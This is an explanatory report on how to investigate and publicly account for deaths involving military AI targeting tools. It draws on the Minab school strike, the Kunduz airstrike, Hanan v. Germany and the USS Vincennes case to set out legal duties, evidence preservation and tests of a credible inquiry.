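# How to investigate and publicly report harm involving military and intelligence AI

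## What is an AI-involved incident in a secret domain, and what makes an investigation credible?

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort more information than their staff could read, to suggest what or whom to act against and, in some weapons, to carry out the last seconds of an attack. When one of these systems contributes to a wrongful death or arrest, the state responsible usually holds almost all the evidence and keeps most of it secret. Investigators then have to find out what happened and give people who cannot see the files a reason to believe their findings.

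An AI-involved incident is harm, or a near miss, in which an AI system supplied, ranked, filtered or acted on information that led to the outcome. The software need not have malfunctioned. A program that passes on a wrong address meets the definition, and so does one that puts the only contrary report at the bottom of a long list, where nobody reads it. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, argue that asking only whether a machine mistook one building for another treats AI as a separate source of error, when in practice it works inside a chain of databases, screens and people. Their example is the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. The Pentagon had still published no findings on the strike in late October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted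 Minab Strike* (2026). Near misses leave no bodies and few outside witnesses, so nobody learns from them unless someone inside the service records them.

### Where AI enters military and intelligence work

The broadest use is data fusion, in which software merges satellite images, intercepted calls, drone video and older files into one map or record. The US military's Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform, does this. It is also a decision-support system, meaning software that proposes or ranks targets or conclusions for a person who then decides. According to reports that Woodcock and Dorsey cite, it now incorporates general-purpose language models, including xAI's Grok and Anthropic's Claude. A fusion system can fail by joining this morning's photograph of a building to a ten-year-old file on who occupied it. The merged record looks current, and nothing in it shows the officer that the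 occupancy information is out of date.

Object recognition is a narrower task, in which a model trained on labelled images marks vehicles, launchers or people in new ones. If its training pictures of rocket launchers all came from one desert, it may mislabel a water-drilling rig in another desert as a launcher.

Other software ranks the candidates by military value, urgency or confidence, so that staff know where to look first. Suppose a house ranks high because many phones gather there every Thursday, and the house is a clinic. A reviewer with an hour might find that out, but Woodcock and Dorsey report a US ambition to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds.

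Intelligence agencies also use travel, contacts and phone records to score people and decide whom to put on a watchlist or under surveillance. An aid worker who crosses the same checkpoints and calls the same village elders as a militant courier may get a similar score. She could be refused a visa, detained or put on a strike list, and in the milder cases she may never learn that anything happened.

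Finally, AI steers some weapons. A drone may stay locked on a chosen object after jamming cuts the link to its operator. If the operator picks a truck and the lock slips to a bus overtaking it, no person makes the error that kills the passengers.

In every use but the last, a person normally acts on the software's output before any harm occurs. This makes the cause harder to trace, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should raise doubt. The officer who approved a strike may not know which facts on the screen came from a human analyst and which came from a model.

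### Why states keep the evidence secret

Some of the reasons are good, and an airstrike that involved no AI illustrates them. On 4 September 2009, a German colonel near Kunduz, Afghanistan, ordered two American jets to bomb a pair of fuel tankers that insurgents had hijacked and that had got stuck on a sandbank. An informant had told his command post, through an interpreter, that only insurgents were there. The bombs also killed civilians, including two brothers aged twelve and eight. Their father, Abdul Hanan, brought a case against Germany at the European Court of Human Rights, and *Case of Hanan v. Germany* (2021) became a leading judgment on how a state must investigate such a strike.

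Secrecy rules chiefly protect the people, sensors and techniques a state uses to gather intelligence, which officials call sources and methods. In the days after Kunduz, insurgents might have used a full transcript of the informant's reports to work out who had been close enough to the river to see the tankers. The jets' thermal images would show an enemy how much such a camera can make out at night.

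Another obstacle is originator control, the rule that nobody may pass on or publish classified information without the consent of the agency or ally that supplied it. The German prosecutor's file on Kunduz held American cockpit video and NATO reports and rules of engagement. A government in that position may want to publish but have no right to, and if it publishes anyway, its allies may share less in future.

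States also hide the limits of their weapons, and with AI they have good reason to. A finding that a recognition model confuses drilling rigs with launchers under certain conditions may explain a massacre, but publishing it would help an enemy build decoys or disguise launchers as drilling rigs.

Embarrassment and fear of a lawsuit are bad reasons to withhold information. Executive Order 13526, the 2009 US order on classification, barred officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law or administrative error, or to spare an agency embarrassment. The weakness of such a rule is that the people who apply it often work for the organisation that could be embarrassed, and readers cannot tell whether a redacted paragraph protects an informant or conceals a mistake. Protecting a fair trial, however, can justify delay while a prosecution runs.

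The good reasons for secrecy also weaken with time. The Strasbourg judgment, issued more than eleven years after the bombing, describes the night almost minute by minute and even notes that the colonel had at least seven calls put through to the informant.

### The kinds of investigation

Officials use the word "investigation" for exercises with quite different aims.

| Kind | Who conducts it | Purpose | Usual outcome |
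|---|---|---|---|
| Initial assessment | The unit or its headquarters, within hours or days | To decide whether wrongful harm is plausible | A closed file, or a referral |
| Command investigation | Officers whom a commander appoints, from that command or one above it | To establish facts for the commander | Findings, and recommendations on discipline, training or procedure |
| Safety investigation | Specialists who work apart from blame and punishment | To prevent a recurrence | Safety recommendations |
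| Criminal inquiry | Police and prosecutors, military or civilian | To decide whether a particular person committed a crime | Charges, or a decision to drop the case |
| Public inquiry | A judge, a panel or a committee of legislators | To tell the public what happened and why | A published report |

The Kunduz airstrike led to nearly all of these kinds of investigation. A drone surveyed the site the next morning. NATO sent an "Initial Action Team" and then appointed a board, which reported in late October. The German military police also wrote a report, federal prosecutors opened a criminal inquiry, and a committee of the German parliament examined the affair for more than a year and a half. The prosecutor's list of evidence does not include a safety investigation.

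These labels matter because the purpose of an inquiry determines which questions investigators ask. The German prosecutor dropped the case in April 2010, mainly because he accepted that the colonel had believed only insurgents were present. To reach that decision, he had to establish what the colonel thought and roughly how many people the bombs had hit, but not why the colonel had declared "troops in contact", the condition for getting the jets, when no German soldier was in contact with the enemy. Germany's lawyers told the European Court of Human Rights that the prosecutor had explained why any breach of the rules of engagement was irrelevant to criminal liability.

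If a decision-support system were in the informant's place, an officer who honestly trusted its label would also lack criminal intent, and the prosecutor could close the file without anyone asking why the label was wrong. The public may therefore learn nothing about the AI from a finding of "no crime" after an AI-involved incident, even if that finding is correct.

### When the law requires an investigation

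Two bodies of law impose a duty to investigate. Under the laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, states must investigate war crimes that their own forces may have committed and, where appropriate, prosecute. The European Court of Human Rights treated this duty as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a particular treaty. The duty does not cover every civilian death. Denmark, France, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom, intervening in the Hanan case, argued that the laws of war contain no general duty to investigate all such deaths and that this omission is deliberate.

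Suspicion of a crime is therefore what triggers an investigation, and honest mistakes are generally not crimes. When AI is involved, much depends on who knew what. Woodcock and Dorsey contend that attacking on information known to be outdated is arguably reckless, and that if analysts had flagged a record as doubtful, commanders arguably should have known of the risk. On that view, many AI-involved incidents would warrant investigation, but most would not if a military considered only what the last officer in the chain believed.

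The laws of war also give little guidance on how to investigate. The main attempt to fill the gap is the *Guidelines on investigating violations of IHL*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The Geneva Academy, a research institute, began the project in 2014, and the ICRC joined in 2017. The sixteen guidelines, each with a commentary, cover topics from the first recording of information to the structure of the investigating body. They were published in 2019 and are not binding, as *Investigating LOAC violations* (2019), a post on a military-justice blog, pointed out. States still cite them. Germany told the European Court of Human Rights that the evidence-gathering after Kunduz had followed their approach.

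Human-rights law has a broader duty to investigate, because a potentially unlawful death triggers it even without a suspected crime. The standard manual is the United Nations' *The Minnesota Protocol on the Investigation of Potentially Unlawful Death* (2016), which updates a 1991 text. In the wording that Just Security quotes, the duty begins when a state "knows or should have known of any potentially unlawful death", and a reasonable allegation is enough. In combat, if an attack appears to have caused casualties, the military should carry out a post-operation assessment, including of the accuracy of the targeting. Reasonable grounds to suspect a war crime then call for a full investigation. The Protocol, too, is guidance, but it interprets a right to life that is binding under treaties.

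The issue in Hanan was how much that right requires in wartime. The judges held that Germany owed the father a proper investigation because of three facts in combination: international law obliged it to investigate, German law did too, and its agreement on the status of foreign troops barred the Afghan authorities from prosecuting German soldiers. Three of the seventeen judges thought this stretched the court's jurisdiction too far. The ruling leaves open what happens when a European state bombs a country with which it has no such agreement.

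The European Court of Human Rights ruled for Germany on the quality of its investigation. Verfassungsblog's *Tailoring the Jurisdiction of the ECHR* (2021) found that part of the ruling unconvincing. *European Court of Human Rights judgment on Germany’s responsibility* (2021), from ECCHR, the Berlin group whose founder represented the father, expressed disappointment but welcomed the confirmed duty to investigate. The court's reasoning does have a weakness. The judges accepted that the colonel should have had no part in gathering evidence, but excused his involvement largely because the decisive evidence, the radio recordings and thermal images, was secured at once and nobody could have tampered with it. The same reasoning would apply to an AI-involved incident only if someone had kept the system's records.

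Two large gaps remain. First, the judgment binds only members of the Council of Europe, so it places no duty on the United States, which has long maintained that its main human-rights treaty does not govern its conduct abroad. Second, both bodies of law are strongest when someone has died, so in most countries the aid worker with a courier's score can turn only to the overseers of the intelligence services.

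### Why civilian AI-incident rules do not fill the gap

Several governments now require companies to report serious AI failures. Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident, such as a death, to a national regulator. Article 2(3) exempts any system placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private firm. Because the exemption depends on purpose, the Act can cover a tool that scores travellers for the police, but it does not cover the same tool when a spy agency uses it solely for national security.

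The new American state laws regulate the companies that build the most advanced models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. It covers risks such as a model helping to make biological weapons or acting without meaningful human oversight, so a strike that an officer approved would be unlikely to qualify. The New York and Illinois laws that take effect at the start of 2027 also impose duties on developers. No state legislature could order the Pentagon to report a strike, and a developer would rarely have the classified records that show what its model contributed.

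### Six tests of a credible investigation

Because the law is so patchy, meeting the legal minimum is a poor guide to whether an inquiry is credible, and six tests work better. Most of them adapt criteria that the European Court of Human Rights applies. The Court cautions that its criteria depend on one another and that none is an end in itself, and the same is true of these tests.

Independence means that nobody who runs the inquiry or gathers its evidence answers to the people whose conduct is in question. The Court asks that investigators have no hierarchical or institutional connection to those people and that they be independent in practice. At Kunduz, the first team to inspect the sandbank served under the colonel who had ordered the strike. In an AI-involved incident, the people under scrutiny include staff at the firm that built the system and at the office that bought and approved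 it.

Access means that investigators can get the original logs, video, intelligence reports and software, and can question the people involved, without relying on a summary from the unit under scrutiny. The German prosecutor obtained 164 folders from the defence ministry, but he had no power to investigate in Afghanistan.

Technical competence means that investigators can understand this material and test it themselves. The Kunduz precedent is a weak guide here because the judges saw no need to bring in more military experts or to simulate the situation in the command post. Where software shaped the decision, rerunning the same version on the same inputs may be the only way to learn why it produced its output.

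A prompt investigation starts before the evidence disappears and finishes while its findings can still lead to changes. The team at Kunduz arrived almost eleven hours after the bombs fell, came under fire, and found no bodies. Software evidence can disappear as quickly when a contractor updates a model or a server overwrites its logs.

Publicity means that victims and the public receive the findings, the reasoning and enough of the evidence to judge both. The Court requires "a sufficient element of public scrutiny", but how much it requires varies from case to case, and it does not treat disclosure of the investigation file as automatic.

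Consequences are results that outsiders can see, such as a prosecution, discipline, compensation, a corrected database or a withdrawn system. The law is weakest on this point, since the Court recognises no right to have anyone prosecuted. Germany paid 5,000 dollars for each of 91 dead and to each of eleven injured people, as a gesture and without accepting liability. Its prosecutor estimated that the strike had killed or injured about fifty people in all, but nobody has established the true number.

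An inquiry can seldom score well on all six. The German military police team left its base in another city eleven minutes after the colonel's own men had set out for the river, so more independence would have meant some delay. The conflict between access and publicity is more serious. Suppose a missile destroys a family's house, which targeting software had ranked highly because of a phone call that an ally intercepted. One inquiry promises to publish everything it relies on. The ally refuses consent, so the investigators receive only satellite pictures and the strike video. Their report, which anyone can check, shows that no fighters lived there but cannot explain why the software chose the house. A rival inquiry promises secrecy, and its members read the intercept. They discover that the phone had changed hands months earlier, while the software still tied it to the previous owner. Their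 one-page public report blames "an intelligence error". The intercept is closed evidence, meaning that the investigators see it but the victims and the public do not. The family can verify the first report but cannot learn the cause from it, and must take the second on trust.

Abdul Hanan's position was much closer to the second. He received the prosecutor's decision six months late, with the classified passages removed, and argued that relatives cannot effectively challenge a decision based on files they are not allowed to read. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the arrangement, in part because a separate parliamentary committee had examined the same night and given the public a good view of the events.

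## What has the investigation of the Minab school strike shown so far?

The Pentagon has still not published its report on the Minab strike, so outsiders know about the investigation mainly from unnamed officials who described its findings to reporters, and from public video and satellite images. These accounts largely agree on why US forces mistook a school for part of a naval base, but disagree on how much AI contributed.

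### The strike

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, one or more missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The school had once been part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the military force that reports to Iran's supreme leader. According to NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026), satellite images show a wall went up between the school and the base between 2013 and 2016. A Washington Post analysis published in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the school's separate entrances were added in 2015 or early 2016, and an outdoor play area by 2017. The school also had its own website. The attack also hit a public health clinic that had opened behind its own wall in 2025.

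The evidence that the missile was American is strong even without the Pentagon's report. Iranian state media released video of what appeared to be Tomahawk cruise missiles striking the compound, and the munitions expert N.R. Jenzen-Jones told NPR that the United States is the only country in the war that uses them. President Trump nevertheless told reporters on 7 March that Iran was responsible for the strike.

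### From the first finding to the withheld report

Within a week, US military analysts had finished the first two stages of a battle damage assessment, the routine check on whether a strike hit its intended target, and these indicated that the US was responsible, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). Reuters reported the early internal finding on 5 March. Six days later, two unnamed officials told Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, that the strike was a "targeting error" and that US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs operations in the Middle East, had used long-outdated coordinates from another defence agency. According to Futurism's account of a New York Times report, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) supplied the outdated data.

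By then the Pentagon had opened a formal inquiry. An unnamed official told NPR that it would take months and include interviews with everyone involved, from planners to those who carried out the strike. An outside officer leads it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site* (2026), but the military has not named the officer. Members of Congress asked about AI from the start. In March, 46 Democratic senators wrote to the Pentagon, followed by more than 120 House Democrats, who asked directly whether anyone had used the Maven Smart System to identify the school as a target, Air Force Times reported.

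Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, has given the fullest public testimony. On 14 May he told the Senate that a US bomb might have destroyed the school, and that this was the only civilian-casualty incident he knew of in more than 13,600 strikes (Miami Herald, 2026). Five days later he told a House committee that the inquiry was "coming to the end". He attributed the delay to the school's location on an active IRGC cruise missile base, which he said made the case "more complex than the average strike" (Stewart and Zengerle, 2026, *US probe into strike on Iran girls' school near conclusion*). Iran's foreign ministry called this a fabrication.

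Whether the base was active matters for deciding what US forces were entitled to attack nearby, but not for deciding whose missile hit the school. Representative Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the committee, pointed out that after earlier errant strikes the Pentagon had accepted initial responsibility before finishing its investigation. Cooper's timetable also looks odd in hindsight, because the investigators had reportedly given CENTCOM their findings in April. In late June, Trump said he had not read the report and did not think the US was responsible.

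Twenty-five Democratic senators wrote to Cooper and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 13 July (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They asked for the complete, unredacted investigation for Congress, an unclassified version for the public, a plan of specific corrective actions, and a briefing, all within a week. Because they asked for the secret and public versions separately, the Pentagon could not cite classification as a reason to withhold both. A Pentagon official told Reuters that the investigation was "ongoing" (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

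Three days later CNN reported that commanders had never ordered the third stage of the damage assessment. In that stage, analysts, typically from the DIA, review all the relevant satellite imagery and other intelligence to determine what happened and how the strike affected the wider mission. CNN's three sources said this review almost always happens immediately after a noteworthy strike. They also said CENTCOM had "locked down" the interviews so only a handful of officers could read them, although the interviews might have helped commanders who were still launching strikes avoid the same mistake.

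A US official defended the decision to CNN, saying that the formal inquiry replaced the third stage because the case needed a body unconnected to any agency that might have had a role in the strike. This argument has some merit, since the DIA itself had reportedly supplied the outdated data. But one of CNN's sources answered that both reviews could have run at the same time, with the DIA's work as one piece of evidence for the inquiry. The official's argument also does not explain why the interviews stayed closed to commanders. The official explained the months of silence since April by saying that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps, which required more examination.

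The reported reason for the delay changed in October. Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth on 13 October when the report would be released. Two days later Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that senior officials planned to hold it until after the congressional elections of 3 November. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), a hostile retelling, added that the report had been nearly finished for months. If so, the Pentagon's statement that the inquiry was "ongoing" was only technically true.

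In early December, after the elections, there is still no sign of the report. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. On 11 November, Associated Press' *The Latest* (2026) described them as preparing to investigate the administration, over the White House's objections. A committee majority can subpoena documents, which the senators who signed the July letter could not do.

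### How many people died

The published counts range from 155 to 182, and some of them contradict each other.

| Count | Who gave it | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| 155 | Iranian state media, quoted in May by Al-Monitor (2026) | 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, 7 parents, a school bus driver and another adult |
| 157 | UN fact-finding mission, according to EconoTimes | 123 children |
| At least 165 | NPR, in March | "Many" children |
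| At least 168 | A separate UN communication in July, according to EconoTimes | None; based on information received, not a final count |
| More than 175 | Iranian officials, quoted by Stewart and Zengerle | Children and teachers |
| 182 | Iranian state media, quoted by CNN | 168 children and 14 adults |

The figure of 168 is the number of children in one count and the minimum number of dead in another, so someone may have mistaken a total for a count of children. The senators' letter reported at least 175 dead, including about 120 children, which would mean about 55 adults, compared with 35 in the itemised count from state media. The counts of 155 and 157 have the best support because they nearly match in both the total and the number of children, but neither is conclusive. An Associated Press reconstruction, 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026),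 found that no complete list of the dead was available by July and that the number of munitions was also unknown. The UN mission has since put the number at two cruise missiles.

### How a school stayed on the target list

The US military had time to check this target. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) drew on interviews with former military leaders to describe the usual procedure. The compound would have been a "deliberate" target, one that staff choose in advance. It would have been on a list that the US has compiled over decades and that CENTCOM maintains under the scrutiny of military lawyers. Reviewers would have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had seen anything odd, they would normally have asked for a computer-vision comparison of old and new satellite images. If anyone had identified a school,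 the compound would have come off the list.

Another step, target vetting, is optional and checks whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which retells a Los Angeles Times investigation, reported that it is not publicly known whether CENTCOM used vetting in this case. A former senior intelligence official told the newspaper that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable.

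Reporters have reconstructed most of the failures from what people familiar with the inquiry told them. The fullest accounts are the Los Angeles Times report and a September Bloomberg investigation, which *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarised. Officials have not confirmed any of the failures in this table.

| Stage | Reported failure | What the claim rests on |
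|---|---|---|
| Target database | It still listed the site as an IRGC facility | Officials familiar with the inquiry, through Bloomberg (Chennamkulath) |
| 2019 note | An analyst recorded that the site seemed to have become a school, but in a tool with no link to the target database | Los Angeles Times (The Decoder) |
| Later reviews | Staff reviewed the site several more times without updating the database | Los Angeles Times (The Decoder) |
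| Imagery | The pictures were seven years old | New York Times (The Decoder) |
| Warnings | The system flagged the intelligence as dated, and staff ignored this for "expediency" | Press reports in July, which the senators cited with the words "if accurate" |
| Civilian-harm check | Specialists did not assess the site | People involved in the review, through Bloomberg (EconoTimes) |
| Final selection | Staff worked to short deadlines, and some trusted Maven's recommendations too much | Unnamed officials, through Bloomberg (Chennamkulath, EconoTimes) |

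The published dates suggest that the database label misled people more than the age of the imagery did. Pictures seven years old at the time of the strike would date from about 2019, the year the analyst noticed the change. By then the wall, the separate entrances and the play area were all visible from above, so if the reported age is right, the pictures already showed them. Only the inquiry could confirm this inference.

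The weaknesses of the database, MIDB, were already known. It dates from the 1980s and still depends largely on people entering updates by hand. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed to long-standing deficiencies. According to the Los Angeles Times, some of the target data that US forces used in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. An investigation that stopped at the analyst who failed to update one record would therefore miss much of the cause.

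How the strike should be judged depends largely on the reported warnings. If nobody at CENTCOM had reason to doubt the record, the strike looks like an honest mistake for which the whole system was to blame. If the software marked the intelligence as dated and staff went ahead anyway, the strike comes closer to the recklessness that Woodcock and Dorsey describe, and the duty to investigate a possible war crime is harder to avoid. The senators noted that haste was a poor excuse either way, since the administration had spent weeks planning the war.

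Staff cuts help explain why the civilian-harm check was missing. CENTCOM had only one person assigned to that work, an official told NPR, after Hegseth cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams by 90 percent. Those teams help draw up the lists of schools, religious buildings and other sites that forces must not attack. A full team would have been looking for schools, though nobody can be sure it would have identified this one.

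### What part AI played

On 11 March, within two weeks of the strike, the New York Times quoted unnamed officials who thought the error "unlikely to have been the result of new technology" and called it "human error in wartime", according to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. But the newspaper's sources also said that the military was still investigating whether AI models or other data-processing programs had contributed.

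Albergotti's article for Semafor a week later made the case for human error at more length. His sources were former military officials and people familiar with "aspects of the bombing campaign". They said that analysts had missed small changes in satellite images and had either overlooked public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database. They also said the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, whereas this site had been on file for years. Albergotti did not say that any of them had seen the inquiry's evidence, and much of what they said concerned how the process normally works. He also argued that AI could have prevented the disaster, since even an internet search would have found the school. That argument is weaker because AI was already part of the process. The Decoder, relying on earlier reports, wrote that Claude, the language model inside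 Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

Bloomberg's sources in September were closer to the evidence because they had taken part in the internal review. They said that Maven's recommended targets for the first day included the school site, still labelled as an IRGC facility. They also said that some CENTCOM staff were overconfident in those recommendations, and that Maven had cut the time spent on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. Bloomberg did not report that the software had ordered or carried out the strike. Its sources may have had their own reasons for stressing the role of the software or of the staff who trusted it, and without the report nobody can check their account against the rest of the evidence.

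Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that human commanders decide on every strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), a summary of further Bloomberg reporting. In March, Cooper described the AI tools as a way to sift vast amounts of data in seconds so that leaders could decide faster. These statements describe how the system is supposed to work, not what happened to this target. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led CENTCOM, said on 23 October that AI had helped with the targeting but a person had made the final decision. He was giving his own assessment and cited no evidence from the inquiry.

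These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. A person failed to correct the record, Maven may have proposed the site because of that record, and another person may have approved the proposal too quickly. If Bloomberg's sources are right, Minab is an AI-involved incident even though the original mistake was human. Headlines saying the Pentagon has "blamed AI" go further than any of this reporting. The Pentagon has blamed nobody, and the people who spoke to Bloomberg described bad data and hurried staff as well as the software.

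The reporting does not settle whether Maven made any difference. Planners may have intended for years to hit this compound at the start of a war, in which case Maven only reproduced their earlier choice. Or the software may have moved a minor site to the top of the target list, where it got a few minutes of attention instead of a few hours. Klare calls AI's role "unclear" but also reports, citing a preliminary CENTCOM assessment, that the school had been added to an AI-generated target list without proper supervision.

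There may be no records that show whether AI was involved. Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* reports that after US strikes in Iraq in February 2024, an official boasted that AI had helped to find the targets, but CENTCOM later said it "did not know" whether AI had been involved. If the military kept no better records on 28 February, investigators may have had to rely on what people remembered seeing on their screens.

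### What CENTCOM changed afterwards

The military has not published its diagnosis of what went wrong, but it has acted on it. CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Analysts also receive more open-source information on civilian activity near a target, and CENTCOM has tightened its procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before a strike.

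These changes fit the theory that stale data caused the strike. They also suggest that in February Maven either could not check a label against other evidence or did so poorly, though only the inquiry's files could show which. Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, so a flagged error stays there until a person fixes it. Some defence officials and outside experts told Bloomberg that they still fear deadly mistakes from outdated intelligence. The changes also make any later investigation harder, because an investigator would need the software as it was on 28 February, and it is not publicly known whether anyone kept a copy.

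### The six tests applied to Minab

The inquiry is only partly independent. The investigating officer came from outside, and the decision not to use the DIA excluded an agency with a stake in the outcome. But according to the senators, Cooper ordered the investigation, and his command received the findings and restricted the interviews. Senior Pentagon leaders then took over the review, under a defence secretary whose own staff cuts are part of the reported chain of failure. It is not publicly known whether the investigators also examined Palantir's conduct.

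Investigators appear to have had good access inside the military. The leaks include a 2019 note and repeated reviews of the site in later years, which investigators could not have found from a summary alone. The investigation has gaps because US officers could hardly question survivors or inspect the building in Iran, and because the full review of imagery never took place.

There is almost no public evidence about the investigators' technical competence. Bloomberg did not report any source saying that anyone reran Maven on the February data or compared its recommendations with a list that people had drawn up without it. Investigators may also have struggled to get help from Anthropic, the maker of the language model. Klare reported that by May the Pentagon had barred the company from military work.

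Analysts had a preliminary answer within a week, and investigators delivered their findings in about two months, much faster than the German prosecutor did after the Kunduz airstrike. But the report has since been in review for at least seven months. During the review, according to CNN's sources, officers who were still launching strikes could not read what their colleagues had told investigators.

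The case fails the test of publicity. The Pentagon has released no finding, summary or death toll, so the families must rely on leaks, whose sources choose what to reveal. The need for secrecy could justify withholding how Maven ranks targets or which satellites took the pictures, but not whose missile hit the school, which foreign analysts worked out from video. The American rule against classifying information to avoid embarrassment does not help, because the Pentagon attributes its silence to an unfinished investigation, and the rule does not require it to finish.

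The consequences have been almost entirely technical. CENTCOM has changed its software and procedures, which may well prevent some deaths, but outsiders cannot verify how well the changes work. Cooper went no further than testifying that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. No discipline or compensation has been publicly reported, whereas Germany at least paid the victims' families at Kunduz.

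## How can investigators establish what the AI did?

The leaks about Minab do not establish whether staff would have chosen the compound without Maven, and the people involved cannot settle that from memory. An investigator needs the records that the software and its users left, and a way to test what would have happened if one step in the process had been different.

### What to secure in the first days

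Evidence from a targeting system can be lost even if nobody means to hide it. An investigator's first order should therefore be to stop all deletion and updating on the systems involved, or at least to copy them first in a form that would reveal later tampering. The copy has to include every component because, as Woodcock and Dorsey point out, a single interface can combine several models without showing users which one produced an answer.

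| Evidence | What it can settle | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Model and software version | Which program produced the output | An update replaces it |
| Settings | Whether someone had lowered the score a building needed to reach the list | Staff change them between missions and keep no note |
| Input data as it stood then | Whether the software received a wrong fact or misread a right one | Someone corrects the database |
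| Output and confidence scores | What the software proposed, and how strongly | The system keeps only the final target list |
| The operator's screen | Whether a warning or the age of a record was visible | The system redraws the screen from live data |
| Who clicked what, and when | How long a reviewer looked, and at which images | Staff share a login, or the log expires |
| Training and test records | Whether anyone already knew of the weakness | They sit with the supplier or a testing office |
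| Supplier updates | Whether a known fix had failed to reach the unit | They sit in company emails and support tickets |

Investigators can easily confuse what the software produced with what its user saw. Press reports said the software had flagged the Minab intelligence as out of date. The approving officer has a lot to explain if that warning filled the screen, but the people who designed the display also have a lot to explain if it was two clicks away. Only a record of what the screen showed and what the officer clicked can establish which happened.

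Update records can show whether a fix existed before an accident. In 1991 a Patriot air-defence battery in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's computer had run for about 100 hours without a restart, and its clock had drifted. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) traces the failure to a disconnect between the Army's users and the software contractors, and adds that engineers understood the cause and had a fix. An investigator who looked only at the battery would have found that the crew was doing its job, but could have missed that a fix existed.

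### When the tapes contradicted the crew

The best precedent for this kind of evidence is much older than today's AI. On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 people. The crew had mistaken the Airbus for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar, combined the tracks with other information on large displays, guided the missiles and recorded its data on tape.

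On the same day, CENTCOM's commander appointed Rear Admiral William Fogarty to investigate. The Navy sent the tapes by hand, under a documented chain of custody, to its weapons laboratory at Dahlgren in Virginia. Specialists extracted the system's data on the airliner, reconstructed what each operator had done at his console, and compared the results with what the men had told investigators. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which contains Fogarty's findings, includes a timeline of the seven minutes between detection and impact. Fogarty underlined every event that came from the tapes, so a reader can tell recorded facts from recollections.

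The tapes contradicted the crew on the most important point, whether the aircraft was descending. Several men remembered it descending towards the ship, as an attacker might, and put it at about 7,800 feet when the missiles were launched. The ship's report to its superiors that day also gave 7,800 feet and descending. Aegis had recorded a steady climb, to 12,950 feet at launch. Fogarty traced one man's memory of the 7,800-foot figure to the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the wreckage was falling into the sea. An investigator with only the testimony and the ship's report would have wrongly concluded that the aircraft was descending as if to attack.

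The tapes also helped to explain how the airliner came to be identified as an F-14. Soon after it took off, the sailor responsible for identifying aircraft announced that it was transmitting a military code used by Iranian F-14s. The ship's command system had logged only a code of the type civilian aircraft use. The sailor had selected the airliner on his console but left the device that reads such codes aimed near the airport for almost 90 seconds, so it could have picked up a military aircraft parked there.

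Because the testimony differed so sharply from the tapes, Fogarty brought in a psychiatrist and a physiologist. They suggested the cause was "scenario fulfillment", in which the men, once sure they faced an F-14, unconsciously distorted new information to fit that belief.

Even here, the recorded data had limits. Fogarty had no tapes from other ships, though men on the nearby USS Sides also remembered the aircraft climbing. Iran held whatever wreckage and flight recorders survived. The tapes he did have could show what a console displayed, but not what its operator took in. Fogarty never found out for certain why one man kept calling out a falling altitude while his own readout showed a rising one. He suggested that the man was under stress or had mixed up altitude and range.

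Fogarty delivered his report in 25 days. Three weeks later the Pentagon released an unclassified, 53-page version, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

### What did Aegis get wrong?

Commentators now use the Vincennes as a standard example of automation bias. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) calls that bias a primary cause of the shootdown. In Crootof's account, Aegis mislabelled the airliner with a fighter's icon, and the crew fired despite contrary evidence, such as the airliner being twice the size of a fighter.

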